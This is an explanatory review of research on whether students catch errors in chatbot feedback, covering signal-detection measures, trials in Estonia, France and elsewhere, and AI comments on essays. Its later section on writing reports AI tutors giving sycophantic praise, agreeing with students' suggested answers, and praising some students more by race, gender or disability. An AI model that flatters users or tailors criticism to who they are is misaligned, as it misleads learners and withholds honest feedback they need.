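# Teaching students to question AI feedback: what the trials and the research on help-seeking show

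## What it means to accept AI feedback uncritically, and how it is measured

AI feedback is any answer, hint, correction or comment that an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives a student. Much of it comes from chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which write as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right. Students often accept what a chatbot tells them without checking it, and many schools have started to teach critical thinking or AI literacy to change that. Researchers have tested such teaching in experiments that range from a four-minute text to courses lasting months. How well the teaching appears to work depends partly on what researchers measure, because a student can stop accepting wrong answers by rejecting everything, including correct answers.

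In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave final-year secondary students in Estonia maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution underneath. The puzzles came from a competition paper for seventh and eighth graders, so the maths was within reach of an 18-year-old, though each puzzle took some slow reasoning. When ChatGPT's solution was wrong, it still looked trustworthy, and a student would have to work through it to find the mistake. Below the solution was the question "Do you use ChatGPT's recommendation?" Students who answered yes moved on, while those who answered no had to solve the puzzle themselves, choosing among four options that excluded ChatGPT's answer.

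Puppart and Aru chose a task in which students can accept ChatGPT's solution with one click but need a few minutes of thought to reject it, because in ordinary schoolwork, too, checking a chatbot takes more effort than believing it. A student who rejects the wrong solution may still choose another wrong answer. The researchers recorded this separately as human error, because the student judged ChatGPT correctly but got the mathematics wrong.

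Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | Student accepts the output | Student rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

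The table suits a maths puzzle, which has one correct answer, better than it suits comments on an essay. Teachers may disagree about whether a suggested change improves an essay, so a researcher has to define a correct suggestion before counting anything.

### Telling judgement from suspicion

Testing a lesson about chatbots only by counting how many wrong answers students accept doesn't measure whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones. A student who rejects everything gets a perfect score, even though they also reject every correct explanation. A lesson that only made students afraid to use chatbots would therefore look like a success.

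A better test mixes right answers with wrong ones and looks at both rows of the table. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists took up in the 1950s, supplies a way to combine the two. (A radar operator who reports an aircraft at every flicker never misses an aircraft, and is no use to anyone.) Its measure of discrimination, meaning how well a person tells the two kinds of case apart, is d′, pronounced "d prime":

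d′ = z(share of right output accepted) − z(share of wrong output accepted)

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on the bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A student who accepts right and wrong output equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they accept nearly all of it or hardly any.

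The average of the same two z values can be used to measure acceptance tendency, which is how readily a student accepts AI output regardless of whether it is right. The average is positive for a student inclined to accept and negative for one inclined to reject. (Textbooks usually reverse its sign and call the result the criterion.) Four imaginary students show how the two quantities can vary independently.

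| Imaginary student | Right output accepted | Wrong output accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 98% | 85% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Clara | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| David | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Suppose Ben takes a course on the dangers of chatbots and afterwards answers like Clara. He now accepts 16% of errors instead of 50%, but he also rejects half of the correct feedback, and his d′ is unchanged. The course has made him more suspicious but no better at telling correct feedback from incorrect. If he had answered like David instead, with the same drop in accepted errors and no drop in accepted correct feedback, the course would have improved his judgement.

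Anna's row shows why the formula uses z instead of subtracting one percentage from the other. She accepts right output only 13 points more often than wrong output, compared with 34 points for Ben, yet their d′ is the same. In the model behind the formula, each output seems more or less plausible to the student. Right outputs seem more plausible on average, but plausibility varies among both right and wrong outputs, forming two overlapping bell curves. The student accepts any output above a personal cut-off, and discrimination is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A student who lowers the cut-off accepts more of both kinds without changing that distance. Anna's cut-off is so low that she accepts nearly everything, so her two percentages are both near the top of the scale and close together. The model assumes that the two curves are equally wide. If they are not, d′ shifts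 somewhat with the cut-off, and small differences in it deserve caution.

Short tests make d′ hard to calculate for individual students. Students in the Estonian experiment saw four right and four wrong recommendations each, so the share of either kind that a student accepted could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and z is infinite at 0 and 100%. Researchers commonly get round this by adding half an item to the number accepted and one item to the total, which turns four out of four into 4.5 out of five, or 90%. They can also calculate d′ from a whole group's average shares, as the Estonian figures allow. The group value is steadier but not quite the same as the average of the students' own values.

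The share of wrong answers in a test also matters, because a high share can hide the harm done by suspicion. When half the answers are wrong, Ben and Clara each make the sound decision on 67 answers out of 100. If the chatbot is right nine times in ten and each student's rates of accepting right and wrong answers stay the same, Ben makes the sound decision on about 81 and Clara on about 53. Experimenters need plenty of wrong answers to get a useful measurement, so a student who leaves a trial warier may do no worse in its tests but make noticeably fewer sound decisions in everyday use.

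Four other terms come up in the trials. Cohen's d, a common effect size distinct from d′, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Puppart and Aru follow the convention that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group by its odds in another, so 1 means no difference, and a fall in accepted errors from one in two to one in three gives 0.5. A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole classes or schools to conditions, which keeps classmates from passing the lesson on to the comparison group but makes the number of classes matter more than the number of students. A quasi-experiment compares groups that were not formed randomly, such as two existing classes, so a difference at the end may have been there at the start.

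### Critical thinking and AI literacy

Schools offer these lessons under two names, critical thinking and AI literacy. Critical thinking is judging claims by reasons and evidence before accepting them, whether they come from a newspaper, a politician, a friend or a chatbot. AI literacy is knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use and evaluate them. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 review that divides AI literacy into four sub-skills: knowledge and understanding, use, critical evaluation, and ethics.

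AI literacy and critical thinking overlap in critical evaluation. Much of the rest of AI literacy, such as writing good prompts or protecting personal data, has little to do with whether an answer is true, so a student could get much better at these skills and still accept just as many wrong answers. Critical thinking also includes a great deal that doesn't involve computers.

Habits of critical thinking can also mislead a student who does not know how AI systems work. *Allikakriitika on tehisarule jalgu jäänud* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, argues that the usual teaching about sources has not kept up with AI. Estonian schools have long taught students to distrust the first answer they find and to check it in several places, but this works only if the places are independent of one another. ChatGPT, Google's AI overview, a health website and someone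 on TikTok look like four sources, but all four may draw on the same original material. The student who follows the rule then ends up with false confidence. Knowing where chatbots get their material, which is part of AI literacy, would help here.

A student may understand that a chatbot works by predicting the next piece of text and that it sometimes invents things, yet still be unable to tell whether its solution to a particular puzzle is wrong. General knowledge about chatbots helps a student judge how often to doubt them, but finding an error takes knowledge of the subject, such as mathematics, or a method of checking, such as patiently working the puzzle through. Questionnaires in which students rate their own AI literacy therefore cannot replace a test with right and wrong answers.

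### What schools have begun to teach

School systems disagree about whether students should have chatbots in class. Accelerate, an American organisation that commissions evaluations of classroom tools, reports in its post *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) that New York City and Los Angeles have recently moved to restrict generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request), while Miami-Dade in Florida has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students.

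A growing number of American districts take a position between those two, letting students use the tools partly so that they can see them fail. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), a report for the Associated Press, describes a training day in Charleston, South Carolina, a district of 50,000 students. The instructor asked an AI tool for a map of the world, and it labeled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa". She recommended the demonstration to teachers who want children not to trust such tools too much. The district's course for middle and high-school students covers more ordinary situations, such as getting help with a research paper. It warns that a chatbot may cite studies that do not exist and advises students to "always verify any factual information you get from GenAI".

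The map is a memorable lesson, but its errors are easy to spot. Any reader can see that "Sopth" is not a country, but a false step in a maths solution or an invented study with a plausible title shows no obvious sign of being wrong. The map teaches students that AI tools make mistakes, which may lower their acceptance tendency without improving their discrimination. Advice to verify everything gives students something to do, if they have the time and know how to do it. Ray Knauer, a Charleston teacher, told the reporters that the difficulty is finding a balance that neither scares students away from AI nor encourages them to run to it.

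Elsewhere, most of the effort has gone into training teachers. Matt Winters, Utah's AI education specialist, led training for more than 7,000 teachers in a year, almost a third of those in the state's public schools. Thirty-seven states have published guidance on AI for schools, but Gecker and Bynum note that there is no single definition of AI literacy or of how to teach it. They report how many teachers were trained and how many sessions were held, but give no measure of whether students in Charleston, Utah or anywhere else have become better at judging what a chatbot gives them.

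The closest thing to a shared definition comes from the AI literacy framework of the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to their project site, they issued a draft in May 2025, received comments from over 2,000 people in more than 100 countries, and launched the final version on 18 June 2026. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* presents it as a common reference for primary and secondary education, with classroom examples. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD* lists its four domains as engaging with AI, creating with AI, managing AI and shaping AI. Judging whether an answer is correct is therefore one of many aims. The framework sets out what students should learn, and neither body has published results with it on how well students judge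 accuracy.

International results will not be available until after PISA 2029, when the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds will include media and AI literacy as its extra subject. The test will simulate online environments, including social media and generative AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of the plan for the test, names five competences. The relevant one is "Analyse and Evaluate", the ability to "critically assess the purpose, bias, relevance, and credibility" of content from people and from AI. The draft describes competent students as tracing an AI system's claims back to original sources and reading laterally, which means leaving a page to see what others say about it.

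The draft describes three levels of this competence, which are provisional until after a pilot and a field trial. At the lowest level, students have basic strategies for assessing reliability and know that questioning accuracy matters. At the highest, they seek out diverse, credible sources and allow for confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever fits one's existing views. None of the three descriptions mentions accepting AI output that is correct. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues ask for "a healthy dose of skepticism" but don't say how the test would detect too much of it. The final tasks may well address this, but to do so they will need to include some correct AI output.

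Estonia has gone furthest in giving students an AI tool. In its first year, the national programme, AI Leap, covered all 154 upper secondary schools and roughly 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11, according to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants. OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built the students' application on ChatGPT. It is designed to steer students towards reaching an answer themselves. For example, when asked for an essay about Greek gods, it starts with questions about what the essay is for. Euronews (2026) lists training students to question AI outputs among its purposes. Students got access in late January 2026, and by March 7,700 had activated accounts, with just under half of them using the application each week. Eurydice, the European network that reports on education systems, reported in November that the programme is expanding across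 general and vocational education in 2026/27.

AI Leap's developers continuously test the application against 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes. These criteria assess the application's behaviour, not the students' judgement. The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are also running a large randomised trial that combines chat logs and standardised tests with data on motivation, persistence and self-regulation. Apolitical says the learning outcomes are not yet known and that findings are due later in 2026. The outcomes it lists do not include a test of whether students can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

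The programme also commissioned an independent risk analysis from the university's Centre for Ethics. AI Leap's summary lists 12 risks, from data breaches to rising costs. It does not list students' acceptance of wrong answers separately, but the first risk, that the programme may fall short of Estonia's educational goals, is broad enough to include it.

Research on AI in schools is growing quickly. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November review, counts 52 studies able to show cause and effect, up from 20 in March, though it covers AI tools for teachers as well as students. In England, the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces randomised trials for spring and summer 2027. In one, the University of Leeds and its partners will compare biology lessons with and without AI tools for 13- and 14-year-olds in up to 20 schools,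 and explore how well pupils judge when to hand a task over to AI. Pupils make that decision before seeing any output, so those who make it well could still miss mistakes in the AI's answer.

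## How often untrained learners notice a chatbot's mistakes

To credit a lesson with improving students' judgement, researchers need to know how many mistakes students catch without it. Untrained students catch from about one mistake in seven to more than nine in ten, depending on how well they know the subject, how visible the mistake is, and whether anyone has asked them to look for one.

### Errors planted in a statistics course

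Tiffany Wenting Li of Stevens Institute of Technology and three colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic a learner was studying. They placed it on a learning site resembling Coursera. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* that most participants struggled to detect the errors. The university's own account, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), gives the main figures.

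The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and consulted the chatbot when they wanted to. They also had an online textbook and could search the web. Every chatbot response had a button underneath for reporting a problem with it. The researchers told participants to report any problem they noticed and offered a small cash bonus for doing so.

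Even so, a learner had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Participants who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no planted errors. Undetected errors also lowered learners' belief that they could succeed at the subject (self-efficacy).

The study was a quasi-experiment. Li and colleagues used Bayesian causal inference, which estimates an effect while allowing for existing differences between groups. A gap of about 35 percentage points would be hard to explain by such differences alone. However, the practice problems came in the same session as the errors, so these percentages measure the immediate damage, not how long it lasts.

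Participants missed errors for two main reasons. Some checked a response only when it conflicted with what they already knew, which rarely helps beginners because they know little about the topic. Others, especially those new to the topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better. Participants who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly. They may have had better judgement or only been more suspicious, and the 15% figure cannot distinguish the two because it covers only wrong output.

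According to Stevens News, people with less experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report a chatbot's errors, while women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics had larger drops in practice accuracy. A school that counted only error reports could therefore miss some of the students whose accuracy drops most. Li suggests keeping error-prone chatbots for later in a course, when students know the basics. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that give shorter answers or express uncertainty.

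### Vague answers in French science lessons

The statistics chatbot made false statements, but a chatbot's explanation can also be true and too vague to help. Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Understanding* with 63 students aged 14 and 15 from four schools in south-western France. Each student spent an hour on six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5. A later two-hour workshop reused these tasks.

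Each problem came with a suggested first question for ChatGPT, either precise or vague. Students judged the suggestion, used it or wrote their own, and could then keep asking questions for as long as they liked. They rated each answer on a three-point scale, then explained the solution in their own words in at most three sentences. The researchers separately classified ChatGPT's answers as high-level if they explained a mechanism or supported an inference, and low-level if they were vague, circular or gave an isolated fact.

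Students rated 71.4% of the low-level answers and 75.9% of the high-level ones as useful. Their average d′, a measure of discrimination, was 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only 16 of the 63 students correctly judged more than 70% of the answers.

The rating scale probably makes the students look worse at judging answers than they were. The middle rating meant that an answer gave general or incomplete information and did not fully help, but Abdelghani and colleagues counted it as favourable. A student who gave a vague answer this rating was right, but the 71.4% includes it as a mistake. In the extreme case, a student who gave every vague answer the middle rating and every good answer the top one would have perfect judgement but appear to accept every answer.

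The number of follow-up questions students asked doesn't depend on the scale. Only 14 students asked ChatGPT a follow-up question, and they asked 22 in total, against 378 opening questions (63 students with six problems each). The paper also reports that students who rightly found an answer unsatisfactory followed it up 31.8% of the time. But 7 of the 22 follow-ups came after a vague suggested question, which is also 31.8%, so the reported figure may have been calculated on the wrong base, and the raw counts are a safer guide.

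Stopping early mattered because ChatGPT's first answer was often poor. It gave high-level answers to 84.4% of the precise suggestions, 38.9% of the students' own questions and 31.1% of the vague suggestions. On average, students explained 51% of the problems correctly and in depth, although ChatGPT could have helped them solve all six if they had questioned it well and kept going.

Students with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling good answers from poor ones. Students one standard deviation more positive scored, on average, 0.30 standard deviations lower on discrimination, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. Because it is based on d′, this result is better evidence about judgement than the link between low trust and successful reports in the statistics course. However, it is a correlation from only 63 students, and the scale is questionable. Enthusiasm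 may make students less careful, or students who don't notice poor answers may have more reason to be enthusiastic.

Students who said they already knew the topic were also worse at judging answers (−0.35). They rated their own confidence rather than taking a test, so the result is evidence about overconfidence and doesn't show that scientific knowledge is unhelpful.

### When students know they have to check

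Engineering students did far better than the French students in an experiment reported in Deutsch and Oca's *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (2026). (A "hallucination" is a confident but false statement by a chatbot.) Deutsch and Oca first measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gets basic physics wrong. They gave it screenshots of 20 multiple-choice questions from a standard mechanics test, 100 times each, and allowed it to reply only with a letter. It was right 76.25% of the time, and 57.12% of the time on 26 questions from a similar test of electricity and magnetism.

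These rates come from screenshots and one-letter replies, and may not hold for homework that a student types in. GPT-5.1 never answered three of the mechanics questions correctly. On two of those it chose the same wrong option all 100 times, so a student who asked again to check would have received the same wrong answer.

Deutsch and Oca then showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions, two right and two wrong, and asked whether each was correct. All the students had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. They accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). One sentence in the paper describes the students as worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, but the counts show the opposite.

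Applying the formula for d′ to each group's overall percentages shows how far apart these students and the French students were.

| Students | Good output accepted | Poor output accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, aged 14–15 (Abdelghani and colleagues) | 75.9% | 71.4% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Engineering students (Deutsch and Oca) | 78.9% | 7.9% | 2.2 | −0.3 |

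Both groups accepted good output about equally often and differed almost entirely in how they judged poor output. The engineers had an easier task because they were judging whether solutions were right or wrong, rather than clear or vague, in a subject they had studied, and they knew from the question that a solution might be wrong. There were also only four solutions, so a single one could shift the result a good deal. One correct solution in electricity and magnetism accounted for 12 of the 16 mistaken rejections.

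Engineering students who used AI more often were less accurate in judging the four solutions (rank correlation −0.36). In the statistics course, by contrast, people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. Neither team randomly assigned people to use chatbots more, so neither result shows how experience affects judgement.

Students can miss errors even when they know a solution contains them. *VArsity* (2025) describes a power-engineering class of 30 who were asked to analyse the mistakes in a solution by OpenAI's o1, which contained three. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none, for a total of 50 out of a possible 90. One student solved the problem before looking at the chatbot's output, arrived at the same wrong answer, and did not know how to proceed. Solving a problem independently is good advice, but it doesn't reveal a mistake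 that the student and the chatbot both make.

Business students at King's College London did much worse, although they had marks at stake. In *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, Dang and Nguyen gave 211 second-year students an answer written by ChatGPT 3.5 as part of their coursework in econometrics, the use of statistics in economics. Dang and Nguyen write in Innovation News Network's *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?* that the question carried 15% of the marks and that the instructions told students to evaluate the econometrics and ignore the style. Only 20% identified the error in ChatGPT's answer. Students with stronger academic results, better writing and more scepticism about AI were more likely to find it.

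On the final exam, the students who had found the error and those who had missed it did equally well. Dang and Nguyen credit the feedback that students received after the coursework, but the study had no comparison group without feedback, so the gap might have closed anyway. The exam tested econometrics, so the result does not show that the students who missed the error had become better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes.

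The follow-up survey that Dang and Nguyen report in *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* is not usable. According to the paper's text, students who learned how few of their classmates had found the error became less confident and more worried, but the table shows the opposite. Only 43 students replied, and the paper states in one place that 20% failed to detect the error and in another that 20% succeeded. The main study and the researchers' own article both give 20% as the share who succeeded, so that is the figure to keep.

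Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. Between an assessment with a planted error and a correct one, they agreed less with the one containing the error 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1 in the bell-curve model.

### What reporting, rating and accepting can miss

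The studies don't all measure the same thing. To report an error, a learner has to notice it, think it worth mentioning, and interrupt their own work. A count of reports therefore misses learners who notice an error, ignore the chatbot's response and carry on. The cash bonus in the statistics course made learners less likely to stay silent about errors they noticed. The practice results also suggest that few learners noticed errors without reporting them, because those who did should have solved more than 25 to 30% of the problems.

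The gap between noticing and reporting mistakes is easier to see with younger children. Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026), in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, gave 23 German children aged 9 to 13 a voice tutor based on Google's Gemini that could see their screens while they programmed in Scratch, a block-based language. The tutor made a central factual error in 17% of its 1,170 turns about the task. It also missed the child's own mistake in 61.5% of the 603 turns that concerned one. The children corrected the tutor in only 54 of their 1,216 spoken prompts (4.4%), and some of those corrections were complaints about its tone or speed.

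The 4.4% doesn't measure how often children noticed errors, since some may have noticed them without correcting the tutor. One child told someone else in the room that the tutor replied that it was great whenever the child mentioned that the program didn't run properly. Jacobs and colleagues recorded this remark as talk to another person, not as a correction. Other children probably noticed nothing. All the children had watched a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong, but 9 of the 23 still said afterwards that they trusted its answers to always be correct.

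Researchers ask for a rating every time, so ratings don't depend on the learner's initiative, but learners may rate how helpful or friendly a response seems instead of whether it is true. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) tested AI feedback on students' own solutions to physics problems. About 80% of the feedback was correct. Students rated the correctness of correct feedback 4.3 on average and that of incorrect feedback 4.0. The difference was not statistically significant, but only nine ratings concerned incorrect feedback, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. One student correctly protested, "My solution is correct", after the system marked a sound approach as wrong because the axes pointed in an unusual direction.

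Ratings are also a poor guide to what a learner will do. The French students used 75.9% of the suggested questions they had judged poor. A lesson could therefore improve students' ratings without changing how they use a chatbot.

Asking students to accept or reject an answer makes them decide much as they do in ordinary work, and it can be used with right answers as well as wrong ones. But the question prompts them to doubt the answer, as a chatbot in everyday use does not. A student can also reject a wrong answer without knowing what is wrong with it, or accept a right one without understanding it. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), 20 students examined correct physics solutions from ChatGPT or Gemini, and 12 had difficulty following the mathematics. If one of those 12 had rejected the solution, a yes-or-no test would have recorded under-reliance,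 although it is reasonable not to accept a solution one cannot follow.

Asking students how they spot errors misses the most important cases, because they cannot describe errors they never noticed. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), slightly less than half of the comments said that students recognise a hallucination when an answer seems illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Such errors are easy to notice.

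The task also limits how much a lesson can appear to achieve. The engineering students accepted so few wrong solutions that training could hardly have reduced the number, so they could improve substantially only by rejecting fewer right ones. At King's, four in five students missed the error, which left plenty of room for improvement. But the question contained a single wrong answer, so students could have scored higher after a lesson just by becoming more suspicious.

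## AI comments on students' own writing

Students can check a chatbot's answer to a maths puzzle by working through the puzzle, but they have no such procedure for checking its comments on an essay. The AI may suggest adding a counterargument, moving the hypothesis or cutting a paragraph, and a suggestion can make the essay worse even if it contains no factual errors.

### Why a comment is harder to check than an answer

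To judge a comment, a student has to decide whether the problem exists in the draft, whether the proposed change would solve it, and whether the change suits the purpose of the essay. These decisions often have no single right answer, and readers disagree about them. Boies (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence, Peer, and Instructor Feedback Across Scientific Communication Assignments*, compared the scores that an instructor, classmates and ChatGPT-5 gave to the same drafts in three biology courses in Texas. Agreement on total scores was moderate to good. But in one course, where Boies compared scores for 15 infographics, agreement on organisation and on visual design was zero on a scale where 1 is perfect. (Fifteen drafts give only a rough estimate.)

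Students often do not know the standard that a comment relies on. Carless and Boud (2018), in *The development of student feedback literacy*, describe much of this standard as tacit knowledge, which is hard to pass on through explanation. Advice to deepen the analysis makes sense to a student who knows what a deep analysis looks like, but that student might not have needed the advice. Carless and Boud add that lower-achieving students often judge their own work poorly and confuse effort with quality.

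The comment may also flatter the student. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) defines sycophantic praise as "excessive, unwarranted, or poorly calibrated praise toward the user", and its rating scale treats using praise to avoid necessary criticism as a serious case. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) gives an example from statistics exams, where an AI comment says "Good work" before reminding the student that the answer is incomplete. Such personal comments were less frequent when students had lost marks, so the praise did reflect the quality of the answers to some extent. Even sincere praise can draw attention away from the suggestions that come with it.

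Chatbots also tend to agree with the person asking. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students who suggested an answer when asking a language model a question, and the suggestion substantially changed the model's accuracy. More capable models seem less prone to this. An essay already shows the AI the student's view, so a student who asks whether the argument is convincing may get a yes for the same reason.

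Praise can even depend on who the student is. In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), researchers gave language models the same essays with different descriptions of the writer. The comments contained more praise and less constructive criticism when the writer was described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled. A student who receives such comments cannot know that another student would have got criticism for the same essay. Tests in which students accept or reject comments miss this problem, because students cannot accept or reject a criticism that the AI left out.

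### Feedback literacy

Carless and Boud define feedback literacy as the knowledge, skills and attitudes students need to interpret comments and use them to improve their work. Its first component is appreciating feedback, which means understanding that they have to work on comments themselves and not just wait for instructions. The second is judging the quality of their own and other people's work. The third is managing affect, which means coping with the feelings that criticism provokes without becoming defensive. These three make students more likely to take action, the fourth component, by revising the work or doing the next piece differently.

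Making judgements is the component closest to discrimination, but feedback literacy also includes acting on comments and managing affect. A student who correctly recognises a sound comment and then does nothing about it would score well on d′ but learn little. Managing affect is also different with a chatbot. Carless and Boud worry about students who reject fair criticism because it hurts, whereas a student with a flattering chatbot may need to be wary of comments that feel good.

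Carless and Boud recommend that students develop feedback literacy by commenting on one another's drafts and analysing exemplars, which are samples of student work chosen to show what quality looks like. Both activities let students compare pieces of work and so learn some of the tacit standard by applying it. They argue from earlier research and did not run a trial.

### What students adopt and reject

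How often students act on AI comments depends heavily on how they receive them. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) compares three arrangements, each covering more than 14,000 pieces of work. Students edited 28.9% of the pieces when the comments were built into a revision workflow, 18.8% when they only received comments, and 0.2% when they had to request AI help themselves. The last figure is probably so low because few students asked for help. Students may also have made some edits for reasons other than the comments, and the percentages don't measure whether students acted on the right comments.

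Students accept small corrections more readily than larger ones. *Metacognitive Filtering and Cognitive Offloading in AI-Assisted L2 Writing* (Alghamdi and Alghizzi, 2026), a review of research on second-language writing, reports that students rejected comments on structure or argument two to three times as often as comments on surface accuracy. In 12 studies, mostly of advanced learners, students rejected 28 to 47% of the larger suggestions. They may have been using good judgement, because AI comments on argument tend to be weaker than those on grammar, or they may have been reluctant to do the harder revisions. Rejection rates alone are not enough to tell which.

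Zhu, Wang and Searsmith (2025), in *Writing With Machines and Peers*, followed ten graduate students at an American university through an eight-week course in which each wrote a 3,500-word review paper. An AI reviewer scored the first draft against a rubric and answered questions about it. Students revised, received comments from classmates, and revised again. They used the AI mainly to match the rubric and fix the language, and used their classmates' comments to develop concepts and follow the conventions of their field.

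Seven of the ten students sent the AI reviewer fewer than four messages. Some let its scores decide what to revise. One of them had top marks on everything but communication, and so mostly corrected grammar. Another student, whom Zhu and colleagues call Ethan, questioned the AI closely about where to put a paragraph and whether it would harm the academic tone, but disagreed when it advised him to add competing theories. When a classmate suggested a theory Ethan had mentioned himself, he called it a good idea but left it out of the final paper too.

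Zhu and colleagues had no control group, and the AI always commented first, on a rougher draft. Students might have made similar use of any reviewer who came first and scored them on a rubric. The study describes how ten people worked, but it cannot show that the course made them better judges of comments.

Comparisons of AI and human comments are more informative when students don't know who wrote what. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which students who didn't know the source rejected over 40% of the AI comments on their academic writing and under 20% of their instructors'. The students were probably responding to the comments themselves, since prejudice against AI cannot explain this gap. Students in Boies's courses also revised without knowing the sources, but they knew them when they later rated the comments. They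 rated the instructor's comments as more useful and trustworthy than the AI's, and the AI's much like their classmates'.

Unlike some comparisons, *Translating AI and peer feedback in sustainability-oriented STEM teacher education* found no gap between AI and peer feedback in how often comments were taken up selectively or rejected outright. It covers 22 trainee mathematics teachers who received both kinds of comments on teaching tasks they had designed. For each source, they took up comments selectively in 16 of 22 cases and rejected them outright in one. The trainees filtered what they received, but the figures do not show whether they kept the better suggestions.

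For *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 undergraduates at an American university and interviewed 14. Hossain sorts reliance on AI by how much control students keep over the ideas and how critically they evaluate the output.

| Type of reliance | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Strategic | 34.3% |
| Instrumental | 30.9% |
| Dialogic | 30.4% |
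| Dependent | 4.5% |

Strategic users are deliberate and critical, while dependent users let the AI replace their own thinking. Hossain uses "instrumental" to describe a way of using AI in writing, which differs from instrumental help-seeking, where students ask for the hint they need to solve a problem themselves. Students' AI literacy predicted which type of user they were, and their beliefs about the value of AI predicted how much they relied on it.

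Strategic users scored lowest on the outcome measures. Hossain attributes this to the questions, which asked students to rate statements about what they achieved by using AI, so those who used it sparingly scored low however well they wrote. The small share of dependent users is also based on self-reports, so it does not mean that only one student in 22 accepts poor comments.

Students can come to find AI comments less useful as they gain experience with them. In Karjus, Leoste and Õun's *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026), 283 first-year students in Estonia got chatbot comments on up to 13 short essays and wrote a sentence or two about each set. Of these 2,988 appraisals, 57% were favourable, 34% mixed and 9% unfavourable. The share describing usable advice fell from 67% on the first essay to 43% on the last, and students increasingly complained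 of generic advice, misreadings and overly soft praise.

Students may have become better at noticing weak comments, or they may have tired of the exercise. Karjus and colleagues had no comparison group and did not judge whether each complaint was fair. They also ran the essays through an AI-text detector, which labelled 8.5% of the first essays and 40.3% of the last as likely AI-generated. The detector does not officially support Estonian, though it made no mistakes on 50 clear-cut test texts. If its results are roughly right, many students were eventually assessing AI comments on essays they had not written themselves.

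AI comments can help students write better. Liu and Shi (2026), in *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, randomly assigned 312 undergraduates to AI comments, teacher comments or no substantive comments, and analysed data from 287 of them. Both kinds of comment improved the revised essays by about 0.6 standard deviations over the control group, though teacher comments left students more motivated. Students with higher AI literacy did not benefit significantly more (p = 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold).

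Lu and colleagues had teaching assistants vet the AI's suggestions before any reached the 354 students in an economics course. The students' revisions were better than those of students who received comments from assistants working without AI (d = 0.50), but the two groups did equally well on a later test of the material. Because the assistants did the filtering, the trial provides little evidence about students who have to filter comments themselves.

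### Experiments with flawed comments and with training

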